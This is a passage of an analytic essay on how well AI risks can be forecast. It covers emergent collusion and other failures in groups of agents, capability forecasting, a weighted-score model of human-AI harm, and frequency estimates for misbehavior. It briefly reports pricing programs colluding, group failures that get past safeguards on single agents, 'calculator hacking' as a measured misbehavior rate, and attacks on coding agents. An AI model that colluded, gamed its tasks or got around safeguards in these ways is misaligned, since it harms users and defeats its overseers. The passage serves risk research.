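Agents in groups also adapt to each other. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), emergent group behavior can arise when several agents interact over several rounds, particularly if they respond to one another's outputs, and tests of single agents leave a gap there. Williams and colleagues' method tests one reply at a time. They found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but these were mostly conversations between one person and one model, so the result is weak evidence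 about groups of agents.

### Can anyone forecast what groups will do?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven contributing factors, including missing information, network effects and "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack. One case study covers collusion between pricing programs at German gas stations. If such outcomes depend on how agents react to each other over time, examining one agent will not reveal them.

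The 2026 work on groups mostly supports this. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* found that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent group failures, which arose without any instruction to produce them. But it also found that these failures resemble familiar ones from human societies. If that holds more widely, many of the dangers are already known. For example, an economist who sees sellers adjusting their prices to one another would think of collusion, whether the sellers are people or programs.

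*Agentic Microphysics* raises the more serious difficulty that a developer can't learn from a catalogue of dangers which rules of interaction, or which mixtures of agents, will produce them. The catalogue may list collusion as a possibility, but to find out whether five particular agents in a particular market will collude, someone has to run them and vary the rules.

Other researchers expect to forecast capabilities, mostly those of single models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers can predict a model's average error before training it, but sudden transitions make it hard to extrapolate individual abilities, so forecasters now target specific behaviors. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* forecast one ability in small models and also tested for false alarms, using models built so that they could not acquire the ability. When the early warning sign was useful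 to those models for another reason, it still appeared in all ten runs. A stricter sign, which required several parts of the mechanism together, gave no false alarms. So a forecaster has to understand how an ability works as well as what tends to come before it.

Experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm can take months, while new models appear much more often. For a combination of a person and a model, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting the result more quickly from a weighted sum of public test scores.

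A plain sum predicts hazards poorly when they need two ingredients at once. Suppose harm requires a model that is both skilled and compliant, and each property scores 0 or 1. A sum that predicts no harm when only one property is present must give each a weight of zero, so it also predicts no harm when both are present. Adding a term that multiplies the two scores fixes this, but somebody has to know which two to multiply, and must learn that from an inventory or an experiment. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to agent teams has a similar weakness on new kinds of task.

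The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems, because the successful forecasts concern behavior somebody had already named, on inputs similar to those in the test, while Hammond and colleagues are worried about interactions nobody has tested yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expected millions of agents to produce "emergent patterns/behavior we never foresaw or intended". Experiments so far neither confirm this opinion nor rule it out, because they involve far fewer agents and mostly find failures of known types.

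### An answer to each prediction question

These answers apply Maier's scale to the evidence above, and none of the researchers has proposed them.

Whether a hazard is possible is a matter of simple emergence in the best-documented cases, because these hazards combine known ingredients and can be found by listing them. The list can also be used to tell when a hazard becomes possible, which is when the user installs the last ingredient. Prediction is less certain for groups of agents, where the ingredients are rules of interaction that nobody has fully written down. If a hazard has an ingredient missing from everyone's list, it will go unnoticed until it appears in a run.

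The frequency of misbehavior is weakly emergent as long as the test uses current versions of the parts and realistic inputs. Developers can then expect their estimates to be right within a factor of about five for common misbehavior and ten for rare misbehavior, with some larger errors. If there is an attacker, there may be no stable frequency to estimate, because the attacker will repeat whatever works. The only safe course in that case is to assume that a possible theft will happen and remove one of the ingredients that make it possible.

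**When will it occur?** Nobody can predict the exact moment, but for a popular product, knowing the frequency is nearly enough. At 35 cases per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking should appear within the first 3,000 replies or so. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one such failure a day, and less than a 0.1 percent chance of a week without one.

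The timing of an attack is harder to predict because it depends on choices the attacker may not have made yet. In that respect an attack resembles the Flash Crash, where outsiders couldn't see the traders' rules. Attacks are the part of the problem closest to strong emergence in Maier's sense. Willison did predict that coding agents would be involved in a major security disaster in 2026, because they were so vulnerable, and he wrote in August that he would love to be proved wrong by the end of the year.
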